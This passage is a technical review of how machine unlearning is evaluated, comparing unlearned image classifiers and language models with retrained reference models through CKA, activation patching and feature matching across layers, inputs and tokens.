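Zero accuracy on a class doesn't prove that a model has no information about it either. A classifier retrained without a class scores 0% on it because that label was missing from its training data, whatever its layers compute. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) tested eight methods for unlearning 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. One of them, influence unlearning, had almost no effect and left accuracy on the removed classes at 100%. Replacing that model's prediction head with a new one trained only on the retain set lowered the accuracy to 0%, although the layers below the head were unchanged.

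### Retraining from a shared start

A model retrained from random weights without the forget set is the cleanest reference, because the forget set cannot have influenced it. Such retraining is practical for small image classifiers, and Dolgova and colleagues trained groups of 20 ResNet-56 networks this way.

For language models, the usual compromise, used in TOFU, is to start the retrained model from the same pretrained weights as the original. Most retrained vision transformers (image classifiers with the architecture of a language model) also start this way. Dolgova and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on a very large collection of labelled photographs (ImageNet-21K).

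Starting all the models from the same pretrained model keeps the columns of their activation matrices roughly aligned. When the models are compared, most of what they have in common also cancels out, leaving the effect of the fine-tuning data. But all the models contain whatever they learned in pretraining. This isn't a problem for TOFU, because the authors in its dataset are invented, but it matters a great deal when the forgotten class is "bird" and the pretraining data contains many birds.

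Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Suppression or Deletion*. They wanted a test to distinguish deletion, where the information is gone from every layer, from suppression, where it is still in the middle layers but no longer reaches the output. They used ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The classes to forget were birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

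The test relies on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It goes as follows:

1. For each class, pick the dictionary features that best signal it. A good feature is active on pictures of the class and inactive on others. This gives 20 features per class for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette.
2. Match the features of the original model to those of the unlearned model, since their order may have changed.
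3. Run a forget-set picture through both models and read off the features at layer 8, 9 or 10.
4. Change each selected feature $j$ of the unlearned model to
$$\hat h[j]=h_{\text{unl}}[j]+\alpha\,\bigl(h_{\text{orig}}[j]-h_{\text{unl}}[j]\bigr),\qquad \alpha=10.$$
5. Turn the features back into activations, let the unlearned model's remaining layers finish the job, and see whether it now names the forgotten class.

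To check the first step, Jang and colleagues removed the selected features from the original model. Accuracy on the class dropped by 83 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than one point.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class before and after restoration at layer 10. "Retraining" here means fine-tuning the pretrained model on the retain set, and Jang and colleagues count it as one of their 12 methods.

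| Method | What it does | Birds: before → after | Gas pumps: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Fine-tunes the pretrained model on the retain set | 0 → 99.4 | 0 → 99.0 |
| RandomLabel | Trains on wrong labels for the forget set | 0 → 100 | 0 → 99.8 |
| SalUn | Changes only the most sensitive weights | 0 → 96.3 | 0 → 100 |
| L1-Sparse | Fine-tunes with a penalty that shrinks weights | 0 → 99.4 | 0 → 96.9 |
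| SCRUB | Disagrees with the original on the forget set | 6.0 → 100 | 0 → 95.9 |
| Finetune | Trains the original further on the retain set | 46.9 → 94.0 | 0 → 84.7 |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0 → 86.7 | 0 → 82.3 |
| AdvNegGrad | Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0 → 100 | 0 → 82.0 |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter for the forget set | 1.3 → 48.3 | 0 → 38.6 |
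| CF-K | Fine-tunes only the last K layers | 12.2 → 27.2 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| Bad-T | Imitates an untrained network on the forget set | 9.5 → 0 | 0.2 → 1.2 |
| EU-K | Resets the last K layers and retrains them | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Eight of the 12 methods, including retraining, end up above 80% on both datasets. By this test, a model that never trained on CIFAR-10's bird images counts as having only suppressed them. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features inherited from pretraining, which fine-tuning on the other nine classes doesn't remove.

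In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, the retrained model is a perfect reference for untraining CIFAR-10's bird photographs. It can't serve as a reference for a model that doesn't know birds, because $S^{\text{full}}$ would then have to include the birds in ImageNet-21K.

Inherited features explain why the middle layers can represent a bird, but not why the retrained model's head picks the label "bird", for which it had no training examples. Step 4 may be responsible. With $\alpha=1$, it would copy the original's value. With $\alpha=10$, it sets a feature that is 1 in the original and 0 in the unlearned model to 10, presumably far outside the range that either model normally produces. A change this large might lower the scores of the nine familiar classes until "bird" scores highest.

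The test also shows only whether the unlearned model's later layers can use bird information taken from the original model, not whether its earlier layers still supply that information. EU-K, for example, gets a perfect result by resetting the last layers, but it leaves the earlier layers untouched, along with any bird features in them. So a high restoration rate is weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than it looks, and a rate of zero is weaker evidence of deletion. A model retrained from random weights would have been a useful control, since it has no inherited features to restore.

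### The pretrained model before exposure

If the original model learned the forget set during fine-tuning, the pretrained model from before that step was never exposed to it and requires no extra training. But the pretrained model hasn't learned the retain set either, so it can serve as a reference only for the forget set. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small language models from five families, some to forget later and some to keep. They then measured how improbable the facts were under each model, using the negative natural logarithm of the probability, in nats. On the facts to keep, the pretrained model scored 6.6 and the retrained one 2.4.

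Even there, a direct comparison would mix up forgetting with all the other effects of fine-tuning and unlearning. Yang and Yeung found a neat way around this. They wrote a further set of invented facts of the same type and never taught them to any model. For every fact, forgotten or never taught, they calculated the change in surprise from the pretrained model $M_0$ to the unlearned model $C$:

$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{NLL}_C(i)-\mathrm{NLL}_{M_0}(i).$$

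General damage should raise $\Delta$ for both the forgotten facts and the never-taught ones, so if $\Delta$ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts, the unlearned model still has some knowledge of them. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test rejected the original model, which still had all the facts, every time and accepted the retrained model 44 times.

Yang and Yeung looked only at outputs, but the same idea should work for activations. One could write questions about a few more invented authors and leave them out of all training. One could then check whether the activations for the forgotten authors have moved away from the pretrained model's in some way that the activations for the never-taught authors have not.

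They first used a stricter test, with fixed limits on the damage to other knowledge, but only 1 in 45 retrained models passed. They concluded that the limits were at fault rather than the retraining. Any test for knowledge left over after unlearning, including the restoration test of Jang and colleagues, is worth running on retrained models too.

### Models pretrained on filtered data

Neither kind of fine-tuning reference helps with knowledge that a language model learned in pretraining. That requires a reference model whose pretraining data excluded the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering pretraining data this way as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. A model trained on the filtered data could also serve as a reference for unlearning. It comes closer than any other candidate to $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, because a filter removes documents by subject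 and doesn't need a predefined list of examples.

For a fair comparison, researchers would also need a model trained on the full data with the same recipe as the filtered model, and would have to apply the unlearning method to it. Comparing an unlearned Llama with another developer's filtered model would mostly measure the difference between the two training recipes.

Filters also make mistakes in both directions. If the filter misses some dangerous documents, the reference model still learns some of the dangerous knowledge, and an unlearned model could match it without having lost all of that knowledge. If the filter removes harmless biology, the reference lacks knowledge that the unlearned model should keep, and similarity on biology questions will be low for a reason unrelated to unlearning. Training a second filtered model with another seed would show how much of the difference is due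 to chance, but it would double the largest expense.

### The original model as a negative reference

When no never-exposed model is available, some researchers compare the unlearned model with the original and count distance from it as success. *POUR* defines its representation unlearning score in two versions, one for each situation. Both combine a forgetting term $\Phi_f$ and the CKA on the retain set by their harmonic mean:

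$$\mathrm{RUS}=\frac{2\,\Phi_f\,\mathrm{CKA}_r}{\Phi_f+\mathrm{CKA}_r}.$$

If a retrained model is available, both CKA scores compare the unlearned model with it, and $\Phi_f$ is the CKA on the forget set. Otherwise, both scores compare the unlearned model with the original, and $\Phi_f$ is one minus the CKA on the forget set. *POUR* describes the second version as a practical surrogate for the first.

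It can be a poor surrogate, because the retrained model may resemble the original on the forget set. Suppose the two have a CKA of 0.8 there and 0.95 on the retain set. Then the retrained model, supposedly the ideal, gets $\Phi_f=0.2$ and a score of 0.33. A method that scrambles the forget-set activations until their CKA with the original is 0.1, and also has a CKA of 0.95 on the retain set, gets 0.92. So a high score against the original doesn't show that the method changed the activations by the right amount.

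Dolgova and colleagues prove that retraining without some data can add features that the original model never had, as well as remove them. In their example, two signals could predict the label. One is an easy shortcut that works for all the data. The other works for the retain set but predicts the wrong label for the forget set. The forget set is small, but the second signal is so strong there that it cancels out over the whole dataset, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the second signal becomes useful, and in their simple network it eventually becomes much stronger than the shortcut.

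This example is contrived, but they found a milder version of the effect in ViT-Tiny. The model retrained without 20 classes lacked some of the original model's features and had gained others to a similar extent. An unlearning method that only erases features would not reproduce the gains, and comparing the unlearned model only with the original could not reveal this.

### The same data in a different order

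A retrained model is supposed to repeat the original's training procedure, including the order of training. TOFU has only one round of fine-tuning, so the order is easy to overlook. Commercial language models go through several stages, such as instruction following, safety and mathematics, and the developer may get a request to delete data from any of them.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether an unlearning method can reach the retrained model without information about the training order. They studied methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent and NPO.

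Their theorem is about linear regression with more weights than data points. Train one model on dataset $A$ and then on $B$, and another on $B$ and then on $A$. Each stage fits its own data with a penalty for moving far from the previous stage's weights, so the second stage of the first model minimises

$$\|X_B\theta-y_B\|^2+\mu_B\|\theta-\theta_A\|^2.$$

The two models end up with slightly different weights, $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$. Now apply gradient ascent to both, with step size $\eta$, on a forget set of $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$ and answers $y_U$:

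$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta_{t-1}-y_U).$$

Subtract one model's update from the other's and $y_U$ drops out. The difference between the weights, $\Delta\theta$, therefore follows

$$\Delta\theta_t=\Bigl(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Bigr)\Delta\theta_{t-1}.$$

Each step multiplies part of the difference by a factor greater than one. With a single weight, a single forget-set input of 1 and $\eta=0.05$, the factor is 1.1, so a difference of 0.1 grows to 11.7 in 50 steps. For the general case, Yu and colleagues prove that after enough steps the average squared difference between the models' predictions on $m$ test inputs is at least

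$$\frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U\Delta\theta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}.$$

Here $P_U\Delta\theta_0$ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the directions of the forget-set inputs, $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to such differences, and $\rho_\star$ is a growth rate. All three are nonzero, so the two models' predictions diverge exponentially, and at most one of the two models can stay close to any single retrained model.

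Gradient ascent still fails if each unlearned model is compared with its own retrained model instead of a single shared target. One can argue for separate targets because, if training order matters for the original model, it also matters for retraining. But the two retrained models are a fixed distance apart, while the unlearned models move apart without limit, so at least one unlearned model must eventually fail to match its target.

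A more serious limitation is the word "eventually". Gradient ascent on a squared error diverges for almost any model if run for long enough, so nobody would run it that long. The order matters in practice only if it makes a difference within a few steps.

To find out, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models, three Llamas and two Qwens with 1 to 14 billion parameters. There were four stages: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset) and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other stages kept their order. Then they unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. (They chose refusals as convenient test data, not because anyone should want to remove them.)

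After one epoch of gradient ascent, the log probability of refusing had dropped by 14.9 in the Llama-3.1-8B that learned refusals first, by 7.2 and 8.2 in those that learned them second and third, and by only 2.9 in the one that learned them last. For Llama-3.2-1B, the drops were 7.9, 5.3, 6.3 and 0.2. NPO was gentler, but the last position was again the slowest, with a drop of 0.7 in the 8B model against 2.2 to 3.4 for the other positions. Fresh material was the hardest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (Yu and colleagues mention one exception, but their table has two, both with SimNPO on a Qwen.)

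The side effects also depended on the order. For Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, the change in GSM8K accuracy varied by over 20% between orderings. Some models diverged during unlearning even though their predictions beforehand were nearly identical.

In a smaller experiment, they taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts. They did this in six orders, and each time then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, its paraphrase did too. So the order of training can affect whether a method removes a phrase or the content behind it.

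These results apply to methods that use only the forget set's gradients. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also train on retain-set data, including GradDiff, SCRUB and NPO with the retain-set term that many papers add. They also compared predictions, not activations, and their language-model experiments had no retrained model, so the results show that models trained in different orders diverge but not how far each ends up from its target. Still, if the forget set belonged to an early training stage, the retrained model used as a reference has to repeat all the later stages in the same order. Otherwise, it will differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the forget set.

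### One retrained model is not enough

Two models retrained on the same data in the same order still differ, and the random seed is not the only reason. For Yang and Yeung's models, rounding in low-precision arithmetic alone made training unrepeatable. They repeated the retraining several times and measured how much the log-probability of each forgotten fact changed between runs. For 90% of the facts, the change was at most 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In one model family, the limit for 90% of the facts was 2.92 nats, a factor of about 19. An unlearned model that differs from a particular retrained model by less than this may be as close to it as another retraining run would be.

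Similarity scores need the same kind of baseline. Kwon and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, ran every method with five seeds, and compared each retrained model with retrained models from other seeds. To measure how similarly two models behaved, they calculated one minus the difference in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and multiplied the three results. Two retrained models scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100, so their accuracies were almost the same. CKA between retrained models was also below 1, and an unlearned model can be expected to reach at most that lower value. They also compared the original model with originals from other seeds.

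On TOFU, though, the same paper uses a single retrained model as the gold standard. That model gets a perfect forget quality score because the test compares it with itself. A second retrained Llama would probably score somewhat lower, and without one it is hard to tell how much of an unlearning method's shortfall is due to chance.

The seed's effect varies a lot between networks. Dolgova and colleagues picked one retrained model as the reference and computed its CKA with other retrained models and with unlearned ones. For ViT-Tiny, the other retrained models were far more similar to the reference than any unlearned model was. For ResNet-56, the retrained models were much less similar to each other, and models unlearned with AMUN, which fine-tunes on slightly altered versions of the forget-set pictures, were as similar to the reference as the other retrained models were, or slightly more so.

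If retrained ResNet-56 models don't resemble each other much, an unlearned model can resemble one of them as much as the others do without being very similar to it, so the ResNet-56 result is weak evidence that AMUN is as good as retraining. The results for the two networks may differ less because of architecture than because of starting weights. ViT-Tiny began from pretrained weights for CIFAR-100, and ResNet-56 began from random ones. Sharing pretrained weights makes Jang and colleagues' retrained model a doubtful example of ignorance about birds, but it probably also makes retrained models agree with each other, so departures from them are easier to detect.

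It helps to report the similarity between two retrained models as well as the similarity between the original and the retrained model. Suppose that, for some layer of a ResNet, the original and retrained models have a similarity of 0.60, and two retrained models have a similarity of 0.65. An unlearned model that scores 0.63 is then more than halfway from doing nothing to perfect success, but the range is so narrow that ordinary variation between seeds could explain the score. If the two retrained models instead had a similarity of 0.95, a score of 0.63 would be a clear failure. Yong and colleagues calibrate their audit of image classifiers against independent retraining runs for this reason.

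Dolgova and colleagues compare groups of models. They take 20 retrained models, find the main directions of variation in each one's activations, and cluster the directions that respond to the inputs in the same way. They treat each cluster as a feature of retraining and check whether any model in a group of 20 unlearned ones has a matching direction. They then reverse the check to find features that only the unlearned models have. To set the threshold for a match, they use pairs of independent groups of retrained models, which should be similar.

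The result depends somewhat on the size of the groups. Two groups of retrained networks look more alike with 30 models than with 10, because a larger group is more likely to contain a match for any given feature. The method also needs dozens of training runs, which rules it out for pretraining a language model but not for TOFU.

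## How do the chosen layer and inputs change the result?

The same pair of unlearned and retrained models can look nearly identical or clearly different, depending on which layer a tester compares and on which inputs. Yong and colleagues compared an original ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, with models retrained without one class. On pictures of that class, CKA was about 0.9 in the early layers but only 0.58 in the last layer before the prediction head. In that last layer, CKA was 0.92 on pictures of the other nine classes.

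### Early layers look alike in almost any pair

ResNet-18 processes a picture in four stages, and Yong and colleagues compared each stage's output in their models with the same stage's output in one retrained model. After the first three stages, nearly every model scored about 0.9, including the original, which had unlearned nothing. The exceptions were UNSIR and Boundary Shrink (which moves class borders so that forget-set pictures fall into neighbouring classes), because both damage the network from an earlier layer on. The other methods separated clearly only after the fourth stage, whose output goes straight to the prediction head. Yong and colleagues therefore ran their main comparisons there.

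An early layer can have a CKA score of 0.9 even if unlearning hasn't changed it the way retraining does. In the same three stages, the shift cosine was close to zero, so unlearning and retraining had moved the average activation in unrelated directions. CKA was high because the original model already resembled the retrained one.

Early layers mostly detect edges, colours and textures, which help classify almost any image. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 develop similar early layers, even though the two datasets have different classes. If changing the whole dataset affects these layers so little, leaving out one class in ten will hardly affect them.

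The inputs also raise scores in early layers. Two nearly identical photographs of a ship get similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, while a ship and a frog get less similar ones. This pattern therefore appears in both of the tables that CKA compares. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between two ResNets with random weights, but only 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy, which share learned features. The paper's corrected score first removes the part of each table that the similarity of the raw pictures predicts. This lowers the random pair's score to 0.43, well below the trained pair's.

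Comparing only the final layer can mislead too. *Unlearning Comparator* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that plots CKA layer by layer, with separate curves for the forgotten class and the others. In one example, two unlearned ResNet-18s had changed by similar amounts in the final layer, which outputs the class scores, but at the start of the fourth stage one had a CKA of 0.246 and the other 0.822. The paper concludes that the second model still encodes much of the forgotten class there. That makes sense if the comparison is with the original model, but 0.246 isn't necessarily the better score. A retrained model may be much more similar to the original than that, in which case the first unlearned model has changed too much.

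### The same outputs by a different route

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, compared all three pairs of models at every layer. They fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, on CIFAR-100, then unlearned 3,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. One method, Fine-tune, continues training on the retain set. The other, NegGrad+, combines this with gradient ascent on the forget set.

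Early layers were very similar between any two of the original, retrained and unlearned models. Larger differences appeared in the later blocks and the final normalisation step. They were concentrated near the output in ViT-Small, but built up in steps in Swin-Tiny, which progressively merges neighbouring image patches.

The unlearned model's internal representations were not necessarily closer to the retrained model's than the original model's had been. Yet its outputs matched the retrained model's well. Zhao and colleagues score outputs with the same product of three accuracy matches that Kwon and colleagues use, where 1 is a perfect match. NegGrad+ raised this score from 0.619 to 0.931 for ViT-Small and from 0.670 to 0.975 for Swin-Tiny. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal path of retraining.

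This conclusion depends on defining success by outputs. Anyone who wants the activations to match as well could take the same results to mean the methods failed. The comparison also has no second retrained model to show how much similarity to expect, and its heatmaps don't separate forget-set pictures from the rest. There may also have been little to change, because the forget set consisted of individual pictures, not a whole class, and the retrained ViT-Small still classified about 69% of them correctly.

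### Where the answer forms in a language model

In a language model, the best layer to test depends on the fact. Lee and colleagues' activation-patching test for language models copies a retrained model's activations at one layer into the original model and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. A large drop means that the original's activations at that layer hold information about the answer that the retrained model's lack.

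For one TOFU answer, "historical fiction", in a Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers (numbered 0 to 15), the log-probability dropped by less than 0.05, the threshold used for noise, up to layer 5. The drop was 0.05 at layer 7, 0.35 at layer 9, 0.84 at layer 11 and 1.71 at layer 15. A comparison at layer 3 would have revealed almost nothing about this fact, whatever the unlearning method had done. Across the 400 questions about forgotten authors, an average of 10.9 layers per question passed the threshold, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

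In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied activations in the other direction, from one layer of a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on all of TOFU into a model never trained on the forgotten authors, which then finished the computation. The copied activation raised the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that this second model predicted correctly from 61% to 100%.

Copying activations at the last layer is almost guaranteed to work, since little more than the prediction head comes after it, so how early copying starts to work is more informative. For each token that the never-exposed model got wrong on its own, Kim and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which copying succeeded and after which it succeeded at every later layer. This layer varied widely between tokens. The activations at any given middle layer therefore already determine some of the forgotten answers but not others,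 so measuring many layers is safer than picking one.

### Combining the layers

Measuring every layer produces a list of scores, and a plain average of the list gives the early layers, where there is little to find, as much weight as the late ones. Lee and colleagues weight the layers by how much there was to remove. Let $C_l^{\text{or}}$ be the CKA between the original and retrained models at layer $l$, and $C_l^{\text{ur}}$ the CKA between the unlearned and retrained models. The erasure at layer $l$ is

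$$e_l=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{C_l^{\text{ur}}-C_l^{\text{or}}}{1-C_l^{\text{or}}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where "clip" replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The overall score is

$$\frac{\sum_l w_l\,e_l}{\sum_l w_l},\qquad w_l=1-C_l^{\text{or}}.$$

Here is an example with two layers:

| Layer | Original and retrained | Unlearned and retrained | Weight | Erasure |
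|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.02 | 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25 |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 |

The overall score is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.25+0.20\times0.50}{0.02+0.20}=\frac{0.105}{0.22}\approx0.48.$$

Unlearning has closed only about half of the gap, although a plain average of the two CKA scores with the retrained model would be 0.94, which looks like success. The late layer counts ten times as much as the early one in that estimate of the gap closed because its gap is ten times as large.

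Clipping the erasure score can conceal damage. The upper limit has no effect because CKA never exceeds 1, but the lower limit sets every negative score to 0. The late layer therefore gets an erasure of 0 if its CKA stays at 0.80, and also if unlearning pushes it away from the retrained model and its CKA falls to 0.30. Clipping can also conceal damage to one layer when another improves. If CKA in the early layer falls from 0.98 to 0.30 while the late layer improves to 0.90 as before, the overall score is still 0.45, but it would be −2.6 without clipping.

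Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their activation-patching score. Because they clip this score too, a model that has changed more than the retrained model gets a perfect 1. The same model could get 0 under the CKA formula, because the extra change makes it less similar to the retrained model.

The formula's target is also unreachable, because even a second retrained model wouldn't have a CKA of 1 at every layer. If it scored 0.99 in the early layer and 0.95 in the late one, its overall score would be 0.16 / 0.22, or 0.73. A better version would replace the 1 in the denominator and in the weights with the CKA between two retrained models. The unlearned model in the table would then score 0.105 / 0.16, or 0.66. This change would also stop the formula from giving a layer extra weight merely because it varies a lot between training runs. CKA still wouldn't test for particular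 facts, though, and in Lee and colleagues' trials the score was poor at detecting remaining knowledge.

### Forget set, retain set or something else

Yong and colleagues' results for the last layer before the prediction head show how much the inputs matter:

| Inputs | Original and retrained | Two retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.580 | 0.800 |
| Retain set | 0.916 | 0.926 |

A method has room to raise CKA by 0.22 on the forget set but by only 0.01 on the retain set, where the original model's score is already within the range for pairs of retrained models (0.914 to 0.936). CKA on retain-set images alone therefore can't distinguish a model that has unlearned nothing from one that has unlearned perfectly. Retain-set CKA can still reveal damage, so it is worth reporting separately.

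A tester can represent the forgotten material with the training examples themselves or with new examples of the same kind. If the aim is to forget the photographer's 50 withdrawn bird pictures, the tester needs those exact pictures, because others wouldn't show whether the model had memorised them. If the aim is to forget birds altogether, new pictures are also useful, because the unlearning method may have worked only on the ones it was given.

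Dolgova and colleagues compared the same groups of ViT-Tiny models on CIFAR-100's test images and on the forget set. They used their comparison of features between groups, weighted by each feature's strength, instead of CKA. The unlearning methods differed most clearly on the forget set. Some left the features nearly unchanged from the original model, others changed them greatly, and none came close to the features of the retrained models.

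They also tested the models on flower photographs from outside CIFAR-100 and measured how much of the retrained models' features the other models lacked. A score of 0 means that nothing is missing. The original models scored 0.049, better than all eight unlearning methods. Influence unlearning, which hardly changes a model, came next with 0.050, and training on random labels came last with 0.160. Inputs this far from the forget set can reveal side effects, but high similarity on them is not evidence of forgetting, since the original models scored best without any unlearning.

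A model's answers can also change greatly on inputs where its activations barely change. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) studied models that accept both text and pictures, and used debiased CKA to compare their activations before and after unlearning on 100 inputs of each of four kinds: harmful text, harmful pictures, safe text and safe pictures. In one experiment, the researchers trained LLaVA to reject harmful text only. The success rate of attacks with harmful pictures fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA on those pictures was still 0.95. The paper's explanation is that text and pictures share a decision boundary at the output layer, so moving the boundary for one moves it for the other. The relevant change may instead have been in a minor direction, to which CKA gives little weight. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, lower CKA went with a larger change in behaviour.

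Inputs can also make two models look more alike than they are. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a finding that CKA can overestimate similarity when several features often occur together in the inputs, because two models may rely on different ones. This could happen with TOFU, where questions about the same author usually contain the same name. A model that knows nothing about the author can still group those questions together. A model that knows the author's life story will group them too, and CKA may be high for that reason alone. Including sets of questions that differ only in the facts needed to answer them would help.

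Repeating a comparison on other data can show whether its result depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computes the similarity of many pairs of models on one dataset, then on another, and correlates the two sets of scores. The same procedure would show whether a ranking of unlearning methods on one forget set holds on another.

### Which tokens to compare

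A language model computes a separate activation for every token, so the tester also has to choose which tokens to compare or how to combine them. For example, if the answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", a model that was never trained on data about this author could predict most of the first five words from the question, but it would need the forgotten data to predict the name.

Lee and colleagues therefore measure only the tokens that carry the fact. They had GPT-5.2 split each of the 400 answers into an opening phrase and the fact. The activation at each token is used to predict the next token, so they start one token early, at "is", and stop one token before the end of the name. They also feed the correct answer to every model instead of letting it write its own, so all the models process the same text.

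The last token of the question is therefore a convenient but doubtful place to measure activations for TOFU. The activation there has to predict only the first word of the answer, which in this example is "The". The model may already have retrieved the name by then, but predicting "The" doesn't require it.

Averaging over the whole answer avoids having to choose a token but shrinks differences at the tokens that carry the fact. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and two models' activations differ only at the two that carry the fact, by the same amount at each. Averaging over all 20 makes the difference a tenth as large and its variance a hundredth as large, which matters because CKA weights directions by variance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the never-exposed model could already predict 61% of the answer tokens, so most positions give little evidence of whether a model has seen the forget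 set.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) draws the same distinction for training. It separates "forget-specific" tokens from "structural" ones, such as punctuation and common phrases, which a model would often produce even without training on the forget set. Unlearning the structural tokens mainly damages the model's general use of language. The paper notes that correct labels for the two kinds are usually unavailable or very costly. This is also an obstacle to comparing models on the forget-specific tokens alone.

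Another option is to give every token its own row in the activation matrix, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does for small models trained on artificial grammars. This avoids averaging, but most rows still come from the template words. The paper also computes CKA separately for different kinds of sequence. Doing the same for fact tokens and template tokens would show whether a high overall score came mostly from the template.

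Averaging over more tokens also cancels out more of their individual differences, so long texts can look alike whatever they are about. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows this for the cosine between averaged activations and proposes CKA at shared token positions instead. But some of the CKA scores it reports are so close to 1 that a forgotten fact would be hard to detect. When Mistral-7B processed the same sentences in English and French, the mean CKA was 0.9997. For programs in Python and in other languages, it was 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. A few tokens with enormous activations, which are common at the start of a text, might explain the high scores.

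Some researchers instead measure activations while the model writes its own answer. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), for example, compares the last generated token with the average over all of them. This makes unlearned and retrained models harder to compare, because their activations also reflect differences in the text they write. If the unlearned model writes "I don't know" and the retrained model invents a plausible career for an author, their activations will differ even if both models have the same information about that author.

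## Do unlearned image classifiers resemble retrained ones?

Mostly they don't. The unlearned classifiers that researchers have tested often match retrained ones in accuracy, but their activations either stay close to the original model's or end up far from both the original's and the retrained model's. A few methods move the activations towards the retrained model's, usually less than a third of the way.

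Evidence from small image classifiers matters for language models too, because it is the cleanest available. Pretraining a large language model ten times to see how much the copies differ would be too expensive, but small classifiers are easy to retrain. Yong and colleagues retrained ten ResNet-18s in 3,519 seconds, just under an hour, on one A100 graphics processor. If unlearning fails to reproduce retraining in a small network that has to forget one clearly labelled class, there is little reason to assume it succeeds in a language model.

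### A hundred classes of ImageNet

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, worked at a much larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and tried nine methods of unlearning 100 randomly chosen classes. Retraining without those classes took about 78 hours, while the quickest methods took half an hour.

Some methods came close to the retrained model in accuracy. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to label each forget-set picture as the remaining class to which the original model gives the highest probability. It cut accuracy on the forgotten classes from 79.2% to 1.0% and left accuracy on the other classes at 79.5%. DUCK, which moves each picture's activation towards the centre of the nearest wrong class, scored 0.9% on the forgotten classes and 74.6% on the others. The retrained model scored 0% and 76.0%.

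Measured by CKA, however, all nine unlearned models were more similar to the original model than to the retrained one at the layer before the prediction head.

That test is harsh because an unlearned model begins as a copy of the original and inherits the effects of its random starting weights, whereas the retrained ResNet-50 was trained separately from scratch. A model could therefore lose everything it had learned from the 100 classes and still be closer to the original than to the retrained model. A fairer test is whether unlearning brought the model closer to the retrained one than the original was.

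Kim and colleagues ran the models on three image datasets other than ImageNet: Office-Home and DomainNet (everyday objects in several styles, such as photographs and clip art) and CUB (200 species of bird). Averaged over the three, the original model had a CKA of 0.846 with the retrained one. Pseudo-labelling raised this to 0.869 and DUCK to 0.863, which are 15% and 11% of the way from the original's score to 1. The other seven methods made the model less similar to the retrained one.

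Even 15% may be too low, because the paper does not report the CKA between two retrained ResNet-50s. If that CKA were only 0.88, pseudo-labelling would have covered about two thirds of the possible distance.

Forgetting random classes is also a weak test. If the forget set includes one breed of dog, the retrained model still learns about dogs from the other breeds and ends up much like the original. So Kim and colleagues also tested forgetting the 100 ImageNet classes whose activations most resembled those for the pictures in one of the outside collections, such as the birds in CUB.

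The table shows CKA with the retrained model for both kinds of forget set. The last column shows how well the activations separate bird species after the bird-like classes have been removed. In this test, each CUB picture gets the species most common among its five nearest neighbours in a labelled set.

| Model | CKA, random classes (average of three collections) | CKA on CUB, bird-like classes | Species accuracy on CUB, bird-like classes |
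|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.697 | 43.4% |
| Retrained | 1 | 1 | 23.9% |
| DUCK | 0.863 | 0.782 | 33.6% |
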